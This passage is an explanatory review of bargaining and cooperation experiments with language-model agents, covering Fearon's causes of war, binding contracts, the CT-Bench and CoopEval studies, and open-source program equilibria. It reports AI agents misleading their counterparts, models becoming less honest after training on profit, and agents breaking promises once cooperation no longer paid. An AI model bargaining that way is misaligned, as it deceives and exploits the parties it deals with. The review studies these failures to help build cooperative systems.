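# Bargaining experiments that give language-model agents binding commitments, private capabilities or access to each other's code

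## What do ordinary negotiation tests leave out?

In a bargaining experiment with language models, the players are programs that try to agree on how to divide something of value. In each program, called a language-model agent, a language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude chooses the actions, usually with instructions to make its own score as high as possible. These games are of practical interest because companies already let software agents trade assets and would like them to buy, sell and negotiate for customers. AI systems that act for rival firms or governments may also one day find themselves in disputes where failure to agree does far more harm than a lost sale, and games played for points let researchers look for problems beforehand with little at stake. Researchers analyse the games using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose,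 and political scientists' work on the causes of war.

### Haggling over a price

A typical test concerns a single price. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had a buyer and a seller haggle over groceries. Each agent had a reservation price, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would take. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and sent a free-text message. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint; if six rounds passed without a trade, both scored zero. The messages were cheap talk, meaning that they were free to send and bound nobody. A kilogram of rice might be worth $2 to the buyer and $1 to the seller. The surplus, which is what the two gain in total from a deal compared with no deal, would then be $1, and they bargain over how to divide it.

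Current models nearly always close such deals. The five models in that test, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, agreed in 97.5 to 100 percent of trials, whatever each side knew about the other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a test of price bargaining in supply chains, found agreement in 98.4 percent of cases when the buyer moved first and 99.4 percent when the seller did. But its agents took about three rounds where ideally rational bargainers would have needed one or two, and when delay was penalised they realised only about two-thirds of the available surplus.

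Agents can have a high deal rate and still bargain oddly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also varied who knew what. In theory, a seller who knows both reservation prices should do well against a buyer who knows only one, but with Claude Opus 4.7 on both sides, the uninformed buyer took 69 percent of the surplus. The informed side tended to concede towards the ambitious figure the uninformed side had proposed. It also tended to mislead, but gained little by it. When the researchers trained models further on bargaining profit, the models became better negotiators but less honest. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *TERMS-Bench* that deal rates no longer separate the best models. They ran 13 agents against a simulated counterpart with fixed rules, and found that the leading models closed nearly every feasible deal but differed in how much they gained and how well they read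 the other side.

These tests are not trivial, and some study private information, which one party knows and the other does not. But in all of them, failing to reach a deal has only mild consequences. In the grocery test, a deal is always possible and always better than none. Zhang and colleagues include cases where no price suits both sides and the right move is to walk away. Their general framework also gives each party an outside option, which is what it can secure without the other's agreement, but the test they ran sets that option at zero for both. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses much the same design, with alternating offers on one item. No party in these games can take the goods by force, and a party that refuses a deal loses only the chance to trade.

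### Why fight when fighting is costly?

Now suppose that A and B can fight over 100 units of some resource, and the winner takes all of it. Both know that B would win with probability 0.7, and that fighting would destroy 10 units of value for each side. A party's conflict payoff is what it gets if the two reach no deal and either fight or abandon the dispute. Here B's is 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, and A's is 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Both parties therefore prefer any split that gives B between 60 and 80 units to fighting. The set of splits that both prefer to conflict is called the bargaining range. Its width, 20, equals the total value that fighting would destroy.

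The political scientist James Fearon proved in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a range like the one in this example exists under broad conditions. If the whole stake counts as 1 and a party wins with probability *p*, its share can lie anywhere from *p* minus its own cost of fighting to *p* plus the other side's cost. The proof assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither party likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the stake finely. A change in relative strength shifts the range but does not eliminate it. At even odds, for example, B's share could lie between 40 and 60. A strong party should therefore get more than a weak one, but through negotiation rather than fighting.

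Wars happen anyway, and Fearon asked how they could happen between parties that reason correctly and bear the costs themselves. He found three possible explanations.

A party may have private information about its own strength or its willingness to accept the losses of a fight. Asking about these things is of little use, because a weak party gains by pretending to be strong. The other side must guess how much it can demand, and sometimes it guesses too high.

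Even when both sides agree about the odds, a deal fails if they can't commit to it, meaning that one side would later gain by breaking it and nothing would stop that side. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither has reason to believe the other's promise not to shoot.

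Some goods are indivisible, so they allow only a few outcomes, which may all fall outside the bargaining range. If A and B could not split their 100 units, B would get either all 100 or none, and both outcomes lie outside the range from 60 to 80.

Fearon thought indivisibility the least convincing of the three causes, since parties can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. A lottery that gave B the whole stake with probability 0.7 would be worth 70 to B and 30 to A, which is better for both than fighting. But the loser must then accept the result. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) notes that some scholars therefore treat indivisibility as a kind of commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, also argues that indivisibility is the weakest of the three causes, and that the other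 two, especially commitment problems, add a significant risk of pre-emptive war as states compete over advanced AI.

### The commitment problem in its barest form

Game theorists usually show the problem of commitment with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. In the version used here the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with A's payoff first in each cell:

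| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both players get 1, though both would have gotten 3 by cooperating. The gunslingers are in the same position if "cooperate" means keeping to an agreed split and "defect" means trying to take more.

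Neither side in this game is hiding anything, so Dafoe and colleagues conclude that better understanding or communication would not help. Even if the players discuss the payoff table for an hour and promise to cooperate, each will still do better by defecting. Real models may behave differently, and experiments can check whether they do. But a test that only lets the players talk cannot show what would happen if they had something stronger than talk, such as binding commitments.

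The usual price test leaves out four features that could matter in disputes between future AI systems. The parties may be able to make binding commitments, may hide how strong they are, may read each other's programs, and may meet repeatedly over resources they hold.

### Binding commitments

A binding commitment is a restriction on an agent's later actions that the environment enforces. In a price test, the only binding commitment is the sale itself. People get something close to binding commitments from courts and contracts, and AI systems may have more direct means. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that an AI could hand a task to a subagent bound to instructions that the other side can audit. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that an AI system could credibly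 promise to erase a secret after using it, whereas a person cannot choose to forget. Dafoe and colleagues add smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, and tamper-resistant hardware.

The relevant cause of conflict is the inability to commit, and the dispute over 100 units shows how much a commitment could be worth. Suppose a surprise attack improves the attacker's odds, so that B wins with probability 0.85 if B strikes first but 0.55 if A does. B will now keep the peace only for a share of at least 75, which is 85 minus the cost of 10, and A only for at least 35. These minimums add up to 110, so under any split of the 100, at least one side would gain by attacking first. Yet both would be better off with 70 for B and 30 for A than in a war in which they attacked at the same moment. Fearon shows that no split is stable whenever the gain in the odds from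 striking first (here 0.3) exceeds the two sides' combined costs (here 0.2). If both could bind themselves not to strike by surprise, the only alternative to a deal would again be open war at the original odds, and both would again accept any split that gave B between 60 and 80.

Commitments come in several kinds, and the differences matter a good deal for the experiments. Dafoe and colleagues draw two distinctions:

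- A party can make a *unilateral* commitment alone. A *multilateral* commitment takes effect only when all its parties consent; a contract, in the sense used here, is a binding commitment of this kind.
- An *unconditional* commitment fixes an action whatever anyone else does. A *conditional* commitment makes the action depend on what others do, or on some event.

A commitment can be made by one side or by both, and it can be conditional or unconditional. If B locks itself into demanding 75 units and fighting if offered less, its commitment is unilateral and unconditional. If B binds itself to leave A alone provided that A hands over 65 units, its commitment is unilateral and conditional. If A and B both sign for a split of 70 to 30, which an outside mechanism then carries out, they have a contract.

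A commitment's power to support cooperation comes mostly from its conditions, which protect the committed agent from exploitation. If A binds itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate whatever B does, B will defect, taking 5 and leaving A with 0. If A instead binds itself to cooperate if B cooperates and to defect if B defects, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates.

Conditional commitments are harder to build because they bind a party to a whole pattern of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional commitments in human society are multilateral for that reason. One exception is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which each participating American state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same. Together, these one-sided promises work like a joint agreement.

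Hammond and colleagues call commitment power "dual-use", because whoever can make a credible promise can usually make a credible threat too. So this is not a case for giving AI systems as much of it as possible. B's locked demand for 75 may pressure A into accepting 25. But if A has meanwhile locked in a demand for 40, the two will fight over a stake they could have shared.

### Private strength

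In the price tests, the hidden quantity is how much an agent values the goods. In a dispute that may end in a fight, it may be strength, which also affects the other side's payoff if talks fail. If the buyer conceals that the rice is worth $3 to it, the seller may misjudge what the buyer would pay, but the seller still gets zero if there is no deal. If B conceals that it would win with probability 0.9 rather than 0.7, A also misjudges its own payoff from conflict, expecting 20 when it would get 0. A could then reject an offer it would gladly have accepted had it known B's strength.

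AI systems may have many such secrets. Hammond and colleagues list uncertainty about capabilities, objectives and outside options among the sources of costly conflict. They also point out that these failures come from the parties' incentives and that greater capability alone would not eliminate them. A more capable bargainer is better at both detecting bluffs and bluffing.

Fearon analysed a game that shows why talk does not settle the matter. A makes one demand, B accepts or fights, and only B knows how much a fight would harm it. Letting B make a speech first changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided that A does not choose its demands at random. If some form of words reliably brought a softer demand, B would use it whether or not it could bear a fight, so A would learn nothing from hearing it. To be believed, B has to do something that a weaker party would find too burdensome.

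Proving an advantage can also weaken it. According to Fearon, Japan could not convince Russia of the quality of its forces before the war of 1904 just by announcing it, because the Russians had no reason to believe the announcement, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. An AI system whose advantage lay in an undisclosed flaw in the other side's software would face the same problem. Revealing the flaw would prove the advantage, but the advantage would disappear once the other side repaired the flaw.

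### Readable programs

Human negotiators cannot inspect each other's minds, but other agents could in theory read an AI agent's code, as Hammond and colleagues point out. They add that even where the code is opaque, one can run it many times on different inputs. A negotiator with a copy of its opponent could try a hundred offers on the copy before making one to the original. Hammond and colleagues also say that this kind of mutual transparency has yet to find practical uses. The billions of numbers inside a language model are hardly readable in the ordinary sense, though a short program that the model writes to act for it may well be.

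In an open-source game, players submit programs that can read each other's code and then act for them. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is called a program equilibrium, and it can include mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which ordinary play of a single round cannot sustain. DiGiovanni gives the example of a strategy that cooperates if and only if the other party has committed to the same strategy.

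Readable programs again mainly address one cause of conflict, the inability to commit. A program that its author can no longer change is a commitment, and the other side can check it by reading the code. Readable code could also ease the problem of private information. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work by DiGiovanni and Clifton on parties that can choose to reveal a secret only if they are guaranteed not to end up worse off for it. This allows efficient agreements that were previously out of reach. It requires the disclosure to be verifiable, and messages in a price test are not.

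### Repeated dealings over held resources

The buyer and seller of a kilogram of rice meet only once, and the rice doesn't affect any later negotiation. AI agents that run lasting operations would meet the same counterparts repeatedly. Hammond and colleagues expect that companies may soon deploy agents to use or manage shared resources such as communication networks, web services and roads. These agents would enter each negotiation with whatever they had kept from the last one.

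Repeated play can partly make up for an inability to commit. A player who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 5 points instead of 3, but if the other player then stops cooperating for good, the defector loses 2 points in every later round. Dafoe and colleagues similarly describe reputation as an asset that a party puts up as collateral for its good behaviour. Repetition does not help Fearon's gunslingers, because a player whom the first betrayal eliminates cannot punish it. It also creates a new way for private information to cause harm, since a party may fight a dispute that is not worth fighting so that later opponents will think it hard to push around.

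A further difficulty arises when the resources being divided may also determine the parties' future strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that the Soviet Union wanted for the defence of Leningrad because, Fearon argues, the Finns did not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. Both sides may prefer a concession to a war, but one side cannot safely make it because the other cannot commit to leaving its new strength unused. For AI systems, the obvious counterpart of territory is computing power, since a party that gains it in one round can run more copies of itself in the next. Anyone designing such a game would need to account for Fearon's condition that this kind of war is possible only if the smallest feasible transfer greatly shifts the odds of victory. If the parties can trade the resource in small enough pieces, they can keep adjusting the balance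 between them and no longer have this reason to fight.

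## Do enforceable contracts help language-model agents cooperate?

A contract can remove the commitment problem from the Prisoner's Dilemma by making defection unprofitable. Suppose that A and B both sign a contract under which a player who defects against a cooperating partner must pay that partner *t* points, and that the environment collects the payment automatically. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
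|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | *t*, 5 − *t* |
| A defects | 5 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − *t* by defecting, so cooperating is better when the payment *t* is above 2. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when *t* is above 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation A's better choice whatever B does. With *t* at 3, for example, defecting against a cooperator earns A 2 instead of 3, but with *t* at 1.5 it still earns 3.5.

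Under such a contract, A does not need to trust B or predict what B will do. If the contract works, both players cooperate and get 3 each, and neither owes the payment. Both have good reason to sign, because without the contract they would play the original game and get 1 each.

### Why both sides have to sign

Jackson and Wilkie (2002), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that players may not reach the best total result when each can bind itself to payments without the other's consent. This finding limits a view many economists have held, that people whose actions affect each other will arrange payments that lead to the best total result if bargaining is free and contracts are binding.

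Mutual promises to pay for cooperation may not substitute for a contract, because a player can gain by changing its promise. Suppose A and B each promise to pay the other 2 points for cooperating. Cooperation is then never worse than defection. But A can instead bind itself to return whatever B pays it, which cancels B's promise, and to pay B 1.1 points if B cooperates. A will then defect, since that is better for A whatever B does. B can predict this and will cooperate for 1.1 points rather than defect for 1. A ends up with 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 points instead of 3, and B could try to do the same to A.

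Jackson and Wilkie proved that an outcome of a two-player game can survive such manoeuvres only if each player gets at least as much as they would if they alone could make promises. Here each player could get almost 4 that way, but the two players' payoffs never total more than 6, so mutual cooperation does not survive.

A one-sided promise can leave the player who receives the money worse off. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example with two options, X and Y. If both players choose X, both get 0. If both choose Y, the first player gains 10 and the second loses 3. If they choose differently, both lose 2. The first player needs to promise only 1 point to make the second willing to stay at Y, since the second then loses 2 whether it stays or switches to X. The players gain 7 in total, but the second would have preferred that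 neither could make promises, because both would then have chosen X and got 0.

A veto solves both problems. If any player can cancel all the promises before play starts, the players can respond to an attempt to rewrite the deal by cancelling everything, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma would leave A with 1 instead of 3. Geffner and colleagues think that parties can seldom void each other's binding promises in practice, so they propose that players instead add promises in small, capped steps, continuing only while everyone agrees. In the example, the first player could promise 1 point in each of six steps, and the two would end with 4 and 3. Each step is too small to upset the outcome that the players fall back on if somebody cheats, so cheating only ends the process. Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in nearly all finite games.

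Requiring both agents' consent does not determine how they split the gains, however. If A could make B a take-it-or-leave-it offer, A could propose that both cooperate and that B transfer 1.9 points to A, with a large penalty for defecting. B would end up with 1.1 points, slightly more than the 1 point it would get without the contract, and A would end up with 4.9.

### Contracts between learning programs

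Researchers first tried such contracts on reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. The paper proves that rational agents will always reach the highest total reward if they can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. In the proof, the proposer keeps the entire gain, as A does above. The guarantee fails if several agents can propose contracts, because an agent can then gain by steering towards situations in which the others must give it more reward to get its agreement.

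One test game, Cleanup, rewards agents for eating apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. A contract in which the others pay for each piece of rubbish removed gave agents a reason to clean. With contracts, groups of two, four and eight agents usually earned far more than agents that learned separately. In the harder games, ordinary training was not enough, so the agents first had to practise under randomly chosen contracts. Humans designed the contracts for each game, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

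Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler kind of contract, in which players exchange fixed shares of whatever they earn, so the contract doesn't have to define defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player would have to hand over 40 percent of its points. A defector would then keep 60 percent of 5 points, which is 3, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation. They measure how hard it is to get cooperation in a given game by the share that players can keep.

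### Letting language models write the terms

Besides choosing a number, language models can propose terms in ordinary language, argue about them and decide what to leave out. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) test this with CT-Bench, which they built from an older research game with coloured tiles.

Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a 4-by-4 board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Those two corners are green, seven of the other squares are red, and seven are blue. Moving onto a square uses one chip of its colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips, so neither can enter squares of the other's colour without help. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing. The shortest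 route takes six moves, so a player that uses its own chips for all six finishes with 70 points.

The 80 boards come in three types:

- On 20 *independent* boards, both players can reach the goal with their own chips.
- On 20 *mutually dependent* boards, neither player can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 *asymmetric* boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one chip from Red.

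In the main version of the game, players exchange promises of help. For instance, Red may promise to pay for two of Blue's moves onto red squares in return for similar help. When Blue reaches a red square, Red decides whether to keep the promise. On some boards, both squares next to the goal are the same colour, so one player needs help on its second-to-last move, when the other may need nothing more in return. At those squares, the players whose help was needed broke about 30 percent of their promises.

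Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in up to eight turns of conversation. They tested three forms, each with the help of a separate language model as judge:

- In a *coded trading contract*, the players agree which squares each will pay for. The judge turns the agreement into a structured list, both players confirm it, and the game carries out the payments automatically. A player that has run out of the chips it owes scores zero.
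- In a *prose trading contract*, the players negotiate over the same thing, but nobody writes a list. The judge rereads the whole negotiation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
- In a *points contract*, each player agrees to give the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal itself.

Six models from 2025 played: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, and a large and a small Qwen 3 model. In the main tests, each model played against a copy of itself (self-play). The researchers told each agent to be selfish and to cooperate only if doing so would strictly benefit it. They also gave each agent the best routes for both players, so that the test would measure bargaining rather than route-finding.

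Averaged over all boards and models, the results were:

| | Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both players finish |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.77 | 60% |
| Points contract | 0.78 | 62% |
| Prose trading contract | 0.75 | 57% |
| Coded trading contract | 0.89 | 79% |

Only the coded trading contract made much difference to joint reward, and only for three of the six models. It raised the reward from 0.72 to 0.88 for GPT-4.1, from 0.66 to 0.90 for the larger Qwen model and from 0.52 to 0.82 for the smaller one. The other three models had already scored between 0.84 and 0.97 without contracts, and their scores changed by 0.02 or less.

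Two further tests suggest that the contracts helped mainly by solving a commitment problem. In the first, players swapped chips on the spot, so nobody had to rely on a promise, and coded contracts raised the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84. The second paired different models on the mutually dependent boards. Without a contract, the smaller Qwen model, moving first, accepted GPT-4.1's help and then broke 96 of its own 102 promises. It averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With a coded contract, they averaged 65.2 and 48.5. When GPT-4.1 instead played Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept every promise, their combined score was slightly lower with a contract than without one.

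Broken promises don't fully explain the results. Llama 4 Scout broke 53 percent of its promises in self-play but did better without contracts than GPT-4.1, which broke 23 percent. Some pairs did badly because they refused useful deals, and negotiating before the game gave them another chance to make one.

### Why prose contracts did harm

On the mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61 percent of games without a contract, where either player could break a promise. Both finished in 79 percent of games with a coded trading contract, but in only 46 percent with a prose contract, even though the game enforced it.

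Prose and coded trading contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 for each player. But each player needed help with two squares on these boards, so the typical contract was incomplete and the players had to arrange the rest during the game. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4 with a coded contract, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with a prose contract. Wyse and colleagues found that when models declined to trade, they cited the existing contract in their written reasoning 94 percent of the time under prose contracts and 74 percent under coded ones. The agents seem to have assumed that the contract would get them to the goal. Gaps are probably easier to notice in a short list of squares than in a long conversation.

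A poor judge could have produced the same result, and the evidence against this explanation is incomplete. Wyse and colleagues found that the judge should have refused only three of the 1,155 moves it approved under prose contracts. That check does not cover moves the judge wrongly refused, which would also have stranded a player.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each kind of contract. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the extra games changed how often both players finished, by about 10 percentage points under prose contracts and by 3 or less under coded trading contracts. But the harm from prose contracts does not seem to be an accident of the main test, because it appeared again when players swapped chips on the spot. In that version, joint reward on the mutually dependent boards was 0.93 without a contract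 and 0.64 with a prose one.

### Four ways to support cooperation

CT-Bench compares contracts with one alternative, promises that players can break. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts with several other arrangements that can make cooperation rational for selfish players. They used four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but individuals gain by defecting:

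- The Prisoner's Dilemma, here with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- The Traveller's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
- A public goods game, in which three players each keep a point or put it in a pot. The pot grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point of its own contribution.
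- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but the second gets 20 and the first nothing if the second keeps it all.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen 3 model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Every combination of models played every game three times, except under the reputation systems described below, where partners changed each round. Each model made more than 8,000 decisions. Each was prompted to get the highest possible score. The prompts left out the games' names so that models would be less likely to recite a familiar answer.

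In the plain games, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. Tewolde and colleagues then added one arrangement at a time:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again and again, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
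- *Reputation*: players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- *Mediation*: a player may hand its decision to a mediator, which acts according to how many players have done so. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for one that delegates alone.
- *Contracts*: each action carries a payment to or from the other players, as in the derivation above, but only if everyone signs.

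The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one and voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each agent then decided whether to sign the winning contract, or whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

In theory, all four arrangements can support cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium of the plain game, rational players can reach it in equilibrium under contracts or mediation. The same holds under repetition and the fuller reputation system if another round is likely enough. In each proof, everybody plays for the better outcome and returns to the plain equilibrium if anyone deviates. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an 80 percent chance of another round each time means four later rounds on average, so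 a defector gains 1 point but loses future cooperation worth more than that.

The results differed widely. On the scale below, 0 is the score if everyone defects and 1 is the score if everyone cooperates. The "after selection" column gives the average after simulated competition between the models, and the last four columns give the scores for each game on the same scale.

| | Average | After selection | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveller's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust |
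|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | – | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

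Contracts did best on average, but much of their lead came from the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they were hardly better than mediation, and in the trust game repetition did best. The agents also wrote their weakest contracts in the trust game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one that made cooperation stable in 83 percent of cases, while the other models did so in only 50 to 67 percent.

### Why arrangements that are equal in theory differ in practice

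The theorem proves only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Each of these arrangements also has an equilibrium in which everyone defects and, if there is a contract, nobody signs it. Whether agents cooperate therefore depends on what the arrangement requires them to work out.

Contracts require little of agents once one of them has written a good one. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a 2-point fine for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, so an agent only has to read the new payoffs. The whole group needs only one competent proposal, and in most settings everyone approved at least one proposal 70 to 90 percent of the time. Tewolde and colleagues found that agents were even more likely to sign the winning contract. Under mediation, weaker models often failed at the last step. GPT-4o sometimes recognised delegating as its best option but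 still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Repetition requires more of the players, because a player gains from cooperating only if the other player responds to it in later rounds. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and the Qwen model often defected in the first round of the Traveller's Dilemma and the public goods game, which gave their partners a reason to defect too. With three players, a player also cannot punish one defector by withholding its contribution without hurting the third player.

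Reputation did worst, and the fuller record lowered cooperation. In theory it should have helped, because an agent that can also see the record of a defector's partner can tell whether the defector was punishing a known defector or just cheating. The models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation under reputation tended to rise when the models saw fewer past rounds. It also tended to rise when another round was less likely, which should have weakened the incentive to cooperate.

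The scores after selection are more encouraging. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which types that earn more than average grow as a share of the population. Without any mechanism, selection removed the remaining cooperators and the score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose almost to 1 because the models that could use these arrangements did well with each other and displaced those that could not. This shows that competition would favour cooperative models under these rules, which matters if users are free to switch to whichever model earns most. It doesn't show that a fixed mixture of models would learn to cooperate, because no model learned anything during the process.

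Before selection, contracts could also hurt an agent that signed them. In the public goods game under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if everyone defects. The Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets if everyone contributes. Both averages varied widely between repeats, but they show that a payment scheme meant to support cooperation can move points from generous agents to selfish ones.

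The comparison also leaves out how hard each arrangement would be to provide. Repetition needs only players who expect to meet again and can remember what happened, but a contract needs someone who can observe every action and force every payment, which the experimenters supplied.

### Bargaining over shares

In the dispute over 100 units in which B was the stronger side, unlike in these games, the two sides disagree about where in the bargaining range to settle. B wants 80 units, and A wants B to have only 60. A contract could enforce any split in the range, but the parties would still have to agree on one.

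CoopEval hardly tests how agents handle conflict over which contract to adopt. Its contracts attach the same payment to an action whoever takes it, so the payments cancel out when all players cooperate. No contract can give one player a larger share of the gains from full cooperation, so selfish agents have little to disagree about. The voting rule removes another source of conflict. If two agents favour different contracts, a vote count or a random draw picks one, and the agents then face a single offer. Tewolde and colleagues chose this procedure because agents facing several similar proposals might fail to settle on the same one.

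The asymmetric boards of CT-Bench come closer to a real dispute over how to divide the gains. Suppose Red has a six-move route of its own and Blue needs one red chip for a route of the same length. Red loses 5 points by giving up the chip, while Blue goes from zero to 75. Any transfer from Blue of between 5 and 75 points would leave both better off. That is a wide bargaining range, and Red has by far the stronger outside option.

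Under coded trading contracts, Red did not gain points from that strength. Blue's average score was 68 percent higher than without a contract, while Red's did not change significantly. In 49 percent of these contracts, each side agreed to pay for the same number of squares, even though only Blue needed help. Wyse and colleagues suggest that Red had difficulty finding a good deal. Blue can compensate Red only by paying for blue squares, which is worth nothing to Red unless it changes its route to cross them, so Red has to plan the new route and the contract together.

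Points are easier to bargain over, and agents in a stronger position used it to get better terms. On 39 percent of asymmetric boards, the points contract paid only one of the two players. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red first demanded 20 points for its help, rejected an offer of 5, and settled for 18 with nothing in return. Red gained most on these boards when it presented an offer as final, averaging 7.4 points after subtracting what it had agreed to pay Blue. But both players earned more than they could have alone in only 10 percent of asymmetric games with points contracts. Many agents signed lopsided contracts and then failed to carry out the cooperation that would have made them worthwhile.

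In both tests, an agent that rejects a contract returns to the ordinary game. It can't commit to a demand beforehand or threaten to leave the other side worse off for refusing. Agents that could do these things might bargain very differently.

Geffner and colleagues suggest a default split that applies if the parties do not agree on one, such as dividing the surplus equally or in proportion to what each would get without a deal. In the dispute over 100 units, with conflict payoffs of 60 for B and 20 for A, an equal division of the surplus would give B 70 units and A 30, and a proportional division would give B 75 and A 25. Both sides would do better under either split than by fighting, but A would argue for the equal division and B for the proportional one.

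## Why can reading each other's programs change the outcome?

Programs that can read each other's code can sustain cooperation with less outside help than a contract needs. Each program can make its cooperation depend on the other's code, so a player who submits a program designed to defect loses the partner's cooperation in the same round.

In an open-source version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A and B submit their programs at the same time. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by replacing only its own.

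In the ordinary game, B can gain 2 points by switching from cooperating to defecting, because the switch doesn't affect A's action. In the open-source game, B has to submit different code to change its action, and A's program can react to that code.

### Recognising an exact copy

The simplest program that exploits this cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two economists described it independently in the 1980s, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. If A submits CliqueBot, B's options look like this:

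| B submits | A's program | B's program | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of CliqueBot | cooperates | cooperates | 3 |
| A program that always defects | defects | defects | 1 |
| A program that always cooperates | defects | cooperates | 0 |
| CliqueBot with one comment changed | defects | defects | 1 |

A's program defects against anything but an exact copy of itself, and B can earn at most 1 when A's program defects. B therefore does best by submitting a copy. The same reasoning applies to A, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium in which both players earn 3.

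The last row of the table shows CliqueBot's weakness. The two programs differ only in a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores, yet they defect against each other. Two companies that each wrote a CliqueBot would get no cooperation unless they agreed on every character. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A program could instead carry a list of approved partners, but somebody would have to think of every acceptable partner beforehand.

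A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, however that program is written. But what B's program does may depend on what A's does, which in turn depends on what B's does.

### Cooperating on a proof

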